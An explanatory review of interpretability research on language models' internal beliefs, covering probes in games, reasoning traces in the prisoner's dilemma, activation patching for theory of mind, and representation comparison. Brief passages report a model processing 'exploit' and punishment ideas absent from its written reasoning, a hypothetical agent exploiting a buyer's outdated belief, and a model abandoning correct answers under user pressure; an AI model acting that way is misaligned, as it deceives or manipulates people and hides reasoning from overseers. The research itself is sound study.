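The table gives a model's payoffs in a game taken from one of the prompts that Sobotka and colleagues used.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time and a probe decodes exactly that from the model's activations. The model can expect

$$0.7 \times 3.7 + 0.3 \times 9.1 = 5.32$$

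points from playing A, and

$$0.7 \times 8.5 + 0.3 \times 4.2 = 7.21$$

points from playing B. If it plays A anyway, it gives up 1.89 points on average despite a correct belief. This failure to turn a belief into the best available move is what the researchers call the *belief-action gap*.

To measure the gap, they calculated the payoff each model would have earned by always choosing the best move for its decoded belief. This payoff was higher than the model's actual payoff in about 95% of games. That figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because it includes very small shortfalls. In the example above, a model that played B 90% of the time would still count, with a shortfall of 0.19 points.

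The average payoffs are more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored about 34, but would have scored about 97 if it had acted on its decoded belief. The gap remained when the researchers used the model's most likely move instead of its full set of probabilities, and when they used its verbal report instead of its internal belief.

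The gap was much smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer closed model. Acting on its stated belief would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two available moves, but in 28.1% of games with three.

Part of the open-weight models' problem was a preference for the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best move, but gave B a lower and much more variable probability when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. In the example above, such a bias could lead a model to choose the wrong move whatever it believed about its opponent.

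Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the decoded beliefs influence the models' moves. They steered each model towards believing it faced a different opponent, then checked whether its moves became more like those it makes when it really faces that opponent. In the game with two moves, this worked in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Steering gpt-oss 20B in poker did little better than chance. Steering also had no clear effect in The Chameleon, but there the researchers used the untrained method that had decoded the secret word poorly.

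A weak steering effect has at least two possible explanations. The model may make little use of its belief, or it may use a richer representation that overlaps only partly with the probe's direction. Training the probe finds the direction that best predicts the right answer, which may not be the direction the model uses to choose its move. *Activation patching*, which copies activations from one prompt's run into another's, can test for causal effects without relying on a probe's direction.

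Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did better with this kind of help. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), it played hide-and-seek, where the seeker tries to match the opponent's choice and the hider tries to avoid it. Its opponents were programs that estimate its next choice. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the program's exact estimate in 54 decisions, the share in which it chose the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

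GPT-5.4 was poor at making that estimate from the history alone. Its reported estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for giving the same answer every time. So GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief but could not reliably report one, whereas Llama's activations contained a good estimate that barely improved its play. GPT-5.4's opponents adapted to it, which made the inference harder, while Llama's followed a fixed strategy. Xie and colleagues also point out that every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same move in this game, so an agent can play well with a badly inaccurate forecast.

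### Following a belief through a reasoning trace

The open-weight models had to answer the two-move game with a single letter. Many newer models first work through the problem in a long text called a *reasoning trace*. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt showed only the last ten and gave a 70% chance of another round.

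The model played 50 games against each of five types of opponent. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. The fourth, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. The fifth, *grim*, cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever.

The researchers cut off the reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about the model's own move. They recorded the probability of each answer. These answers are verbal reports given during reasoning, so they are not directly comparable with beliefs that a trained probe decodes from activations.

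| Opponent | Correct type, before reasoning | Correct type, after reasoning | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning made the model's moves much better against four of the opponents and much worse against tit-for-tat. Cooperation pays against tit-for-tat because the game will probably continue. A player who always cooperates can expect

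$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.7} = 10$$

points in total, while one who always defects can expect

$$5 + 0.7 \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.7} \approx 7.3.$$

Yet the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and defected in return. Its own play contributed to this error by removing the evidence that would have corrected it. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is the same for both types, so even a perfect reasoner could not use it to tell them apart.

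Within the trace, the belief usually settled before the move did. The belief readout reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the trace against the opponent that always defects, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The move readout settled at around 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief.

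That pattern suggests, but does not prove, that beliefs guide moves. The model may just habitually discuss the opponent first and the move last. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed individual sentences and measured how this changed the model's predictions for the rest of the text. In one game, the model noted that its opponent had been cooperating consistently. Removing that sentence affected later sentences in which the model settled on a belief about the opponent. This is evidence that the written reasoning matters, but a direct test would be to change the belief and check whether the move changes too.

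The model also abandoned correct beliefs. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the wrong type, it had the right answer at some earlier point. In one round, it identified tit-for-tat with near certainty for almost twenty sentences, then reread an old defection in the history and changed its mind. The overall percentage probably overstates how often this happened, because some of the "abandoned" beliefs may have been only an initial guess or a brief spike in the readout. Tit-for-tat was the model's answer in about half of all tit-for-tat rounds before it had reasoned at all, and the early readouts could change sharply from one sentence to the next.

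To look for ideas that the trace leaves out, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique called the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

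The average covers many prompts and token positions. Once multiplied by $J_\ell$, a layer's activations can be converted into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to produce.

In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in this list 605 tokens before the trace used the word. In 74% of rounds, words from the same family made the top 20 but never appeared in the trace. Words about punishment came up more often against tit-for-tat, grim and random opponents than against the two whose moves never vary. The model may therefore process ideas about punishment that it does not write down. But checking twenty words at every token makes matches likely, and a game about cooperation and defection could bring up such words without their affecting the move. The researchers did not test whether suppressing these words changes how the model plays.

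### How reasoning changes the link

Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's beliefs had little effect on its moves, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that beliefs seemed to guide moves. Much of this difference probably comes from whether the model reasons first. Before reasoning, the DeepSeek model identified the always-defecting opponent 91% of the time but gave the best reply a probability of only 0.34, a gap between belief and action like Llama's. After reasoning, that probability was 0.94.

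In a reasoning trace, the model writes out its belief and can then use that text when it chooses a move. This fits the finding that the open-weight models responded more to beliefs written in the prompt than to beliefs present only in their activations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, were also mostly free of the bias towards particular letters.

Acting more closely on a belief improves play only if the belief is right, as the games against tit-for-tat show. A model can also find the best move without identifying its opponent. The DeepSeek model identified the random opponent in 26% of rounds but almost always defected, which is the best reply to it. Llama chose the best move 94% of the time in the version of the two-move game where its belief about the opponent's type was hardest to decode. It may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without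 representing the type. Even if researchers can decode an agent's beliefs, they therefore still have to measure its responses to predict what it will do in a group.

### Does decodable information count as a belief?

Calling these decoded estimates "beliefs" is open to objection, because a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, while a belief normally guides what its holder does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate. It should be coherent, meaning that it does not treat a claim and its opposite as both likely, and it should work uniformly across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output.

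The beliefs decoded from games do well on accuracy, but the evidence for coherence, uniformity and use is weaker. Their updates become less coherent as a game goes on. Uniformity is largely untested, because Sobotka and colleagues trained a separate probe for each hidden fact. In Llama, the probe for the opponent's strategy worked best at layer 10, and the probe for the opponent's type worked best at layer 60. Steering had only weak effects, so it is unclear how much the models use these representations.

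Sobotka and colleagues reply that they use "belief" as game theorists do, for an estimate of a hidden fact that matters to the decision. They do not assume that the model uses this estimate, because they want to find out whether it does. They add that every component of the model that reads the activations starts with a linear calculation, so the model can also extract anything a linear probe can find. The payoff comparison also holds even if the probe has not found the representation that drives the move.

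This reply is a better justification for the measurement than for the word "belief". The payoff comparison shows that the models failed to exploit useful information. But a calculation can extract information from a model even if the model never learned to perform it. The belief-action gap is therefore not evidence that a model plays against its own convictions, as a person might.

Another approach is to test, without using activations, whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave models the same case with 16 different questions. In games of Werewolf, for example, the questions included how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf and whether to vote that player out under various conditions. If a model acts as though it has a single belief, one number should predict all its answers. A model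 that puts the probability at 25% should vote the player out if told to do so above 20%, but not if told to do so above 33%.

The researchers inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions changed more when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

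Verbal reports look more useful in these results than in the comparison with probes, but the two studies tested different things. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a model's reports accurately described its opponent, while Smolin and Wilder tested whether they predicted the model's own decisions, which even a false belief can do. The second test is more relevant to forecasting an agent's behaviour, although Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions rather than long games.

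A model's reported belief may predict its behaviour and still hold for only one run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of the same model can therefore reason from identical evidence to different beliefs about the same player.

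## What internal mechanism tracks other people's beliefs

A probe can read a character's belief from a model's activations without showing how the model worked it out. The model might have machinery dedicated to tracking other minds, or it might use general machinery for keeping any outdated record separate from the facts. It might also recognise a familiar type of story and give the usual ending. Memorised stories should stop helping when the plot changes. General machinery, unlike dedicated machinery, should also respond to outdated records that aren't beliefs, such as old photographs.

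### Failures on altered stories

Much of the evidence for memorisation comes from altered tests like the one with transparent cupboard doors. In one that Tomer Ullman devised in 2023, a bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, so the person who finds it can see that it holds popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed many original tests but failed after changes like this one. Sclar and colleagues later generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in many combinations, and selected the ones that were hardest for models. In these worst cases, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026).

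*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave altered stories to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did poorly, but the people also failed half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't prove that a model or person has no theory of mind. The failure may not even come from reasoning about minds, because a story about a transparent container also tests whether the reader considers that people can see through it.

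Another test in the same study shows that a wrong answer can hide a correct inference. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible without knowing that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether the speaker in such stories knew the relevant fact, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it chose correctly every time. Conversely, Llama 2 70B outscored people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was biased towards assuming ignorance.

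Some models pass belief-tracking tests partly by using a shortcut. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories in which two characters paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B correctly identified the colour the observer would expect in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, so failures in small models may not occur in larger ones.

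### Activation patching on a pair of stories

Researchers can get past these ambiguities by intervening in the computation itself, using activation patching between two prompts that differ in one important respect.

Sahin and colleagues use stories about a food truck. In a false-belief version, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model should answer "Elm Avenue" when asked where Alice would go to find the truck. In a matched true-belief version, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and moves to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. The right answer is again Elm Avenue, but Alice's belief is now true.

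The researchers record one attention head's output at the last token of the false-belief prompt, then substitute it for the same head's output in the true-belief prompt. If the head only carries the answer "Elm Avenue", the substitution should change little, because both prompts have that answer. If the head carries the information that Alice's belief is outdated, the model's answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, where Alice would go if she had missed the move. Juniper Lane is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the substitution cannot simply have copied it from the false-belief prompt.

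A *causal mediation score* measures the size of this shift. Let $p$ be the true-belief prompt, $p^*$ the same prompt with one patched head, and $f(p)[y]$ the model's *logit* for answer $y$, which is its raw score for that answer before it converts scores into probabilities. With $J$ for Juniper Lane and $E$ for Elm Avenue, the head's score is

$$s = \left(f(p^*)[J] - f(p^*)[E]\right) - \left(f(p)[J] - f(p)[E]\right).$$

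Suppose the logits are 14 for Juniper Lane and 20 for Elm Avenue before patching, and 15 and 18 afterwards. The score is $(15 - 18) - (14 - 20) = 3$. Elm Avenue still has the higher logit, but patching the head has multiplied the odds of Juniper Lane over Elm Avenue by $e^3$, or about 20. The score can therefore show a head's contribution even when patching that head alone doesn't change the answer.

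### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues computed this score for all 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using three kinds of story about beliefs and two matched tasks that involve no beliefs. In the photograph task, somebody photographs the food truck before or after it moves, and the model must identify the truck's location in the photograph. The other task uses a few lines of Python. If `b = a.copy()`, then `b` is a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, like an outdated belief or photograph. If `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so a change to `a` also appears in `b`.

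For each task, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differed in whether the record had diverged from the facts, in the correct answer, or in both. Changing only whether the record had diverged mainly involved heads in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, while changing only the answer mainly involved heads in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the two sets of belief scores had a correlation of 0.21. Qwen appears to use one group of heads to detect the divergence and another, slightly overlapping group to retrieve the answer.

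The two contributions also add up. If $x_{\text{div}}$ and $x_{\text{ans}}$ are the lists of scores for the single changes, and $x_{\text{both}}$ is the list for pairs that differ in both respects, then

$$x_{\text{both}} \approx x_{\text{div}} + x_{\text{ans}}.$$

The sum correlated at 0.98 with the scores for the double change, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. The match became much weaker when the researchers shuffled heads within each layer, so it depends on the individual heads and not just on their layers. In Gemma-2-27B-it, a model from another family, the sum correlated at 0.99.

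Most of the heads that detect an outdated belief in Qwen also detect an outdated photograph or a copied Python list. The divergence scores correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and Python lists, and 0.87 between beliefs and Python lists. Neither a mechanism dedicated to minds nor one that matches a memorised plot about people leaving the room should respond this way to a list of letters, although a very abstract template could still explain the results.

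Similar scores could come from heads that do different things in each task, so the researchers also tested whether the signal transfers between tasks. They selected 22 heads that detect outdated beliefs and calculated how each head's output differs, on average, between outdated and up-to-date records. They then used the difference from one task to steer the model on a second task. The table gives the shift towards the wrong answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the second task's own difference.

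| Source of the direction | Belief prompts | Photograph prompts | Python prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

On belief prompts, photograph directions shifted the gap between the two answers by 23.2 logits and belief directions by 20.9, relative to random directions of equal size. This is strong evidence of a shared signal, especially since the belief directions had the advantage of being estimated from the same prompts used to test them. Transfer was much weaker in some other combinations, so the three tasks do not use identical mechanisms.

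In the stories, the outdated answer was always the first location mentioned, so a head could have signalled "use the first location" without representing divergence. Sahin and colleagues tested this with Python prompts in which the answer was at the same position in both versions. Patching the divergence heads had 89% to 99% of the effect it had without this control, so position explains little of the result.

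### How the signal reaches the answer

A divergence signal does not contain the answer, so later heads must use it to find the right location in the text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can store a reference to an answer before it retrieves the answer. In the experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct read stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one pair of stories, the original mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other, the correct answer is tea, which is mentioned first.

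When Prakash and colleagues copied activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered tea. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer beer instead. The earlier activations must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story. They call this a *lookback*. When a story specifies that one character can see another's actions, a further lookback adds what the observer saw to the observer's belief.

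Sahin and colleagues found a similar process in Qwen. On false-belief prompts, the retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When the researchers subtracted the average difference between false and true beliefs from the activations just before these heads, the current location got more attention than the old one. However, accuracy on those prompts only fell from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random direction. Adding the difference to true-belief prompts lowered accuracy more, from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random direction. The retrieval heads' attention is probably only one of several ways the model reaches the answer.

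*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides further evidence for a general mechanism. The researchers used sentences in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. They trained a small set of directions to switch the model's answer for one of these contexts, then applied the same directions unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transfer scored 0.71 to 0.89 in three models from different families, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

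Those models have only about 3 billion parameters. The sentences state each belief outright, so the result concerns how a model stores a belief more than how it infers one. In a separate study of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Steele and colleagues found that stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from what a character saw largely shared the same directions. The models used separate directions to select the character's version of events and the real one. But that separation need not be specific to minds, since a model also has to keep what a painting shows separate from reality.

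### Functional localisation

*Functional localisation* is a standard way for neuroscientists to look for a mechanism dedicated to tracking other people's beliefs. They record brain activity while people read stories about false beliefs and closely matched stories about outdated photographs, then identify the regions that respond more to the belief stories. One such region, the right temporoparietal junction, is a main reason to think that people have a specialised mechanism for understanding other minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted functional localisation to language models.

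GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new test items based on material from brain-imaging studies. The items covered seven abilities: reasoning about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge and perceptions, and understanding non-literal communication such as irony. They came in four sets, each with its own controls. One set compared stories about false beliefs and desires with outdated photographs, physical descriptions and mechanical causes. Another used economic games and asked two questions about the same story: what a player believed and how much money the player would get. The other two tested moral intentions and the intentions behind deceptive or ironic remarks.

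The researchers then compared each *unit*, a single number in a layer's output, between the social items and the controls. For unit $i$, the basic comparison is

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{a}_{i,S} - \bar{a}_{i,C}}{\sqrt{s_{i,S}^2/n_S + s_{i,C}^2/n_C}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of items in the social set $S$ or the control set $C$. They selected the units with the largest differences, up to 1% of the total, and *ablated* them by setting their activations to zero. As a comparison, they ablated an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two kinds of item.

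If models use the same mechanism for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, which is working out what speakers mean, ablating the theory-of-mind units should harm both abilities more than ablating the control units does, and should harm basic language skills less. Across 20 models, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 and pragmatics scores by 0.30, on the scale used in the statistical analysis. These drops were 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from ablating the control units. Both differences were statistically credible, but they imply that ablating the control units lowered scores about three-quarters as much.

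Behavioural results also supported this. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with accuracy on pragmatics tests (0.68) and predicted pragmatic ability better than scores on two general language benchmarks did. These results could still reflect some other ability that both kinds of test require.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The ablation did not credibly reduce basic language scores, but its effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than its effect on basic language. Most of the overall result came from two of the four item sets, the ones on beliefs and on economic games. The set on deception and irony should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, yet ablating its units did not have the predicted effect.

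The selected units may not be social at all. In a further test on 13 models, the researchers measured how the ablation affected *entity tracking*, which here meant remembering which box contains which object. For most of the item sets, the ablation impaired entity tracking more than theory of mind or pragmatics. Analogical reasoning suffered less or showed a different pattern, so the ablation did not damage all reasoning equally.

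Localisation finds units that distinguish beliefs from photographs, while patching finds heads that treat them alike. Both results can hold because the two methods can identify different parts of the same model. Localisation subtracts the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which would largely remove a general divergence detector because it responds to both.

The units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found are consistent with some processing being specific to minds, which Sahin and colleagues accept they have not ruled out. But the photograph and Python results make it less likely that the machinery shared by theory of mind and pragmatics is specifically social, since both may draw on a general ability to keep track of information. The present evidence fits a mostly general mechanism with some specialised additions better than a dedicated social module.

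That conclusion comes from simple tasks. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one Python template, always with a single change and two possible answers. They did not test beliefs about beliefs, repeated updates or the varied stories on which models fail most often. They also ran the Python patching and the steering only on Qwen. Newer and larger models may have developed mechanisms that these experiments could not detect.

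### Steering towards better scores

Several researchers have tried to improve models' theory of mind by changing their activations. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B using the difference between correct and incorrect answers to belief questions. Its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief items rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Steering corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. Without results on true beliefs, it is unclear whether steering improved belief tracking or only made the model more likely to say a character is mistaken, as it seems to have done with DeepSeek-7B.

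Chulo and Joshi also found that steering made probes for emotional processes more active and probes for some analytical processes less active. They conclude that emotional understanding underlies successful theory of mind. The evidence doesn't show this, because steering can change both a probe's reading and the model's answer without one causing the other.

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) went beyond steering by training small additions to a model's early layers. The training made it easier for a second copy of the model to read people's beliefs, desires and intentions from the first copy's activations. In negotiations, human judges' ratings of Llama-3-8B's theory-of-mind reasoning rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, a substantial gain that extends beyond multiple-choice questions to conversation. Because the training supplied the correct mental states, the result shows that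 a model can learn to use such information better, but it provides little evidence about how the original model tracked beliefs.

Li and colleagues could recover mental states most easily from the first few layers, but the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues identified are in much later layers. The difference is probably due to their methods. Early activations still contain most of the original dialogue, so the second copy of the model can infer the mental states itself.

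### From the mechanism to social conduct

Suppose two agents negotiate for different sellers, and each detects that a buyer hasn't heard about a price cut. One tells the buyer, and the other charges the old price. If both models use a general divergence detector, the detector's activity could be the same in both. An operator could learn from that activity that an agent had registered the buyer's outdated belief, but not whether the agent would correct the belief or exploit it.

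A further obstacle is the belief-action gap, in which a model correctly infers what someone believes or wants but doesn't act on it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, then offers water. Steele and colleagues found a possible internal counterpart to this gap. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned objects of different colours to different people. Changing one set of internal directions always switched the colour the model reported but never changed the person it chose. Changing another set always changed the person but switched the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B. Still, a researcher who inspected only the directions behind the report could have missed the ones behind the decision.

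A general mechanism would also be hard to remove to make an agent safer. An operator might want to stop an agent from exploiting other people's false beliefs, but the agent would need the same mechanism to remember which file is out of date. When Sahin and colleagues added their false-belief direction to 225 questions about where things were, none of which involved beliefs, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

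## Comparing the internal representations of different models

Suppose an operator has studied the activations of one agent's model and now wants to switch to another company's model. The earlier findings might carry over if both models represent other people in the same way, but the operator can't check this by giving both models the same text and comparing their activations number by number.

To see why, imagine two models with only two activations each, and three situations: Mia moves Tom's keys without him seeing, Mia moves them while he watches, and a printed bus timetable goes out of date.

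| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tom misses the move | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Timetable goes out of date | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Tom sees the move | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |

Model B's vectors are model A's after a quarter turn, which changes $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, so both models contain the same information. In model A, a probe that checks whether the second number is above 3 would find the one up-to-date record, Tom's belief after he sees the move. In model B, the same probe would pick the timetable. Model A's second number is model B's first number with the sign reversed.

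Real models also differ in how many activations they have. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) reduced the activations of five small, independently trained models to 100 numbers each, then found the rotations that best aligned them. To test the alignment, they took a new text's position in one model and found the nearest of 32 texts in another. At the final layer, the nearest text was the same one more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. In the middle layers, rotations matched the text only 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for more flexible linear maps, so these models are not simply rotated copies of one another at every layer.

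Aligning the models' internal representations did not help predict which model would perform best. For one model, Pythia, a question's position in the representation space seemed to predict whether the model would answer correctly. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so the position mostly reflected the type of question. Choosing a model for each question based on the question's position never did better than using the strongest model every time.

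### Comparing distances between situations

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares models without lining them up. A researcher measures the distance between each pair of situations within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so models A and B produce the same list. The table adds two more imaginary models.

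| Pair of situations | Models A and B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom misses the move, timetable | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Tom misses the move, Tom sees it | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Timetable, Tom sees the move | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Model C's distances are different from model A's but come in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Model D orders the pairs differently. Its ranks are 3, 1 and 2 where model A's are 1, 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of

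$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\left[(1-3)^2 + (2-1)^2 + (3-2)^2\right]}{3(3^2 - 1)} = -0.5.$$

Models A and C place Tom's outdated belief nearest to the outdated timetable, while model D places the two stories about Tom together. The models therefore organise the situations differently, but this doesn't show whether any of them would tell Tom where his keys are.

Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since two random orders would match one time in six. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used 21 emotion categories, which make 210 pairs. The study gave twelve small models short passages about people experiencing each emotion. Among the instruction-trained versions of five models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

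Two of these models behaved very differently despite a correlation of 0.81. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in 80% of the test scenarios, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%. Jeong concludes that such differences arise in later processing that draws on a shared representation of emotion. The study did not test this explanation, and one pair of models cannot establish it. There is also no obvious reason why yielding to pressure should depend on how a model arranges emotions. Still, the pair is a clear counterexample to the idea that models with similar representations behave similarly.

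High correlations can also have uninteresting causes. Gabriel and colleagues found that their models agreed at 0.81 on which categories of text were similar, but random groupings of the same texts agreed at 0.63, probably because of features such as word length. In the belief-story templates that Sahin and colleagues used, the outdated answer always came first, so a pattern of distances based on whether the belief was true had a correlation above 0.99 with one based on the answer's position. Two models could match perfectly on such stories because both track word order.

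The results also depend on the method. Jeong extracted Mistral 7B's representations of emotions once from text it had written and once from passages it had read. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.09, far lower than the correlation between two models measured in the same way.

### A single score for similarity

Linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a closely related method that compares whole layers with a single score. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each situation and one column for each activation in the first model, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

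$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's activations or rescaling them all equally does not change it. Models A and B therefore score 1.

Two models can contain the same information and still get a low score. If we multiply only the first number in each of model A's vectors by ten, the CKA between the new vectors and the originals falls from 1 to about 0.66, although a probe could read exactly the same facts from both. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features as causes of misleadingly low scores. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also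 lower the score of two otherwise identical representations.

High scores can be just as misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated representations score above zero, and that this baseline rises with the number of activations relative to the number of situations. A comparison using 50 social stories and models with 4,000 activations per layer would therefore have a high baseline. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With two 32-layer models, that is the highest of 1,024 scores, which is more likely to be high by chance than a single score.

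Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the situations in one model, so that Tom's story in the first model might be paired with the timetable in the second. They repeat this many times and recompute the score each time to see what scores chance alone produces. If a study reports the maximum score over all layers, they also take the maximum after each shuffle.

This correction matters for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a popular claim that would make models much easier to compare. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. Gröger and colleagues found that after the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in CKA and other measures of overall structure. Models still increasingly agreed on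 which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

The dispute is unresolved. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so overall convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so their disagreement is hard to interpret.

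Even strong convergence between two models' representations would be a poor predictor of their behavior. Both models could represent bluffing as similar to lying, yet only one might bluff in a negotiation. A low CKA score is also a poor predictor, since two models can represent a game differently and still choose the same moves.

### Giving each model the same probe task

A comparison of whole layers may miss the fact that matters for an interaction, such as whether an opponent is likely to defect. Researchers can instead choose that fact, train a separate probe for it on each model, and compare how accurately the probes read it from new examples. Sobotka and colleagues used games as a shared probe task of this kind, although they mainly compared each model's beliefs with its own reports and moves. Researchers also have to find the best layer to probe in each model. In *What, Where, and How*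 (2026), a study of how two models process computer code, the corresponding bands of layers were 12 to 13 layers apart. Comparing models at the same layer could therefore make one look unfairly worse.

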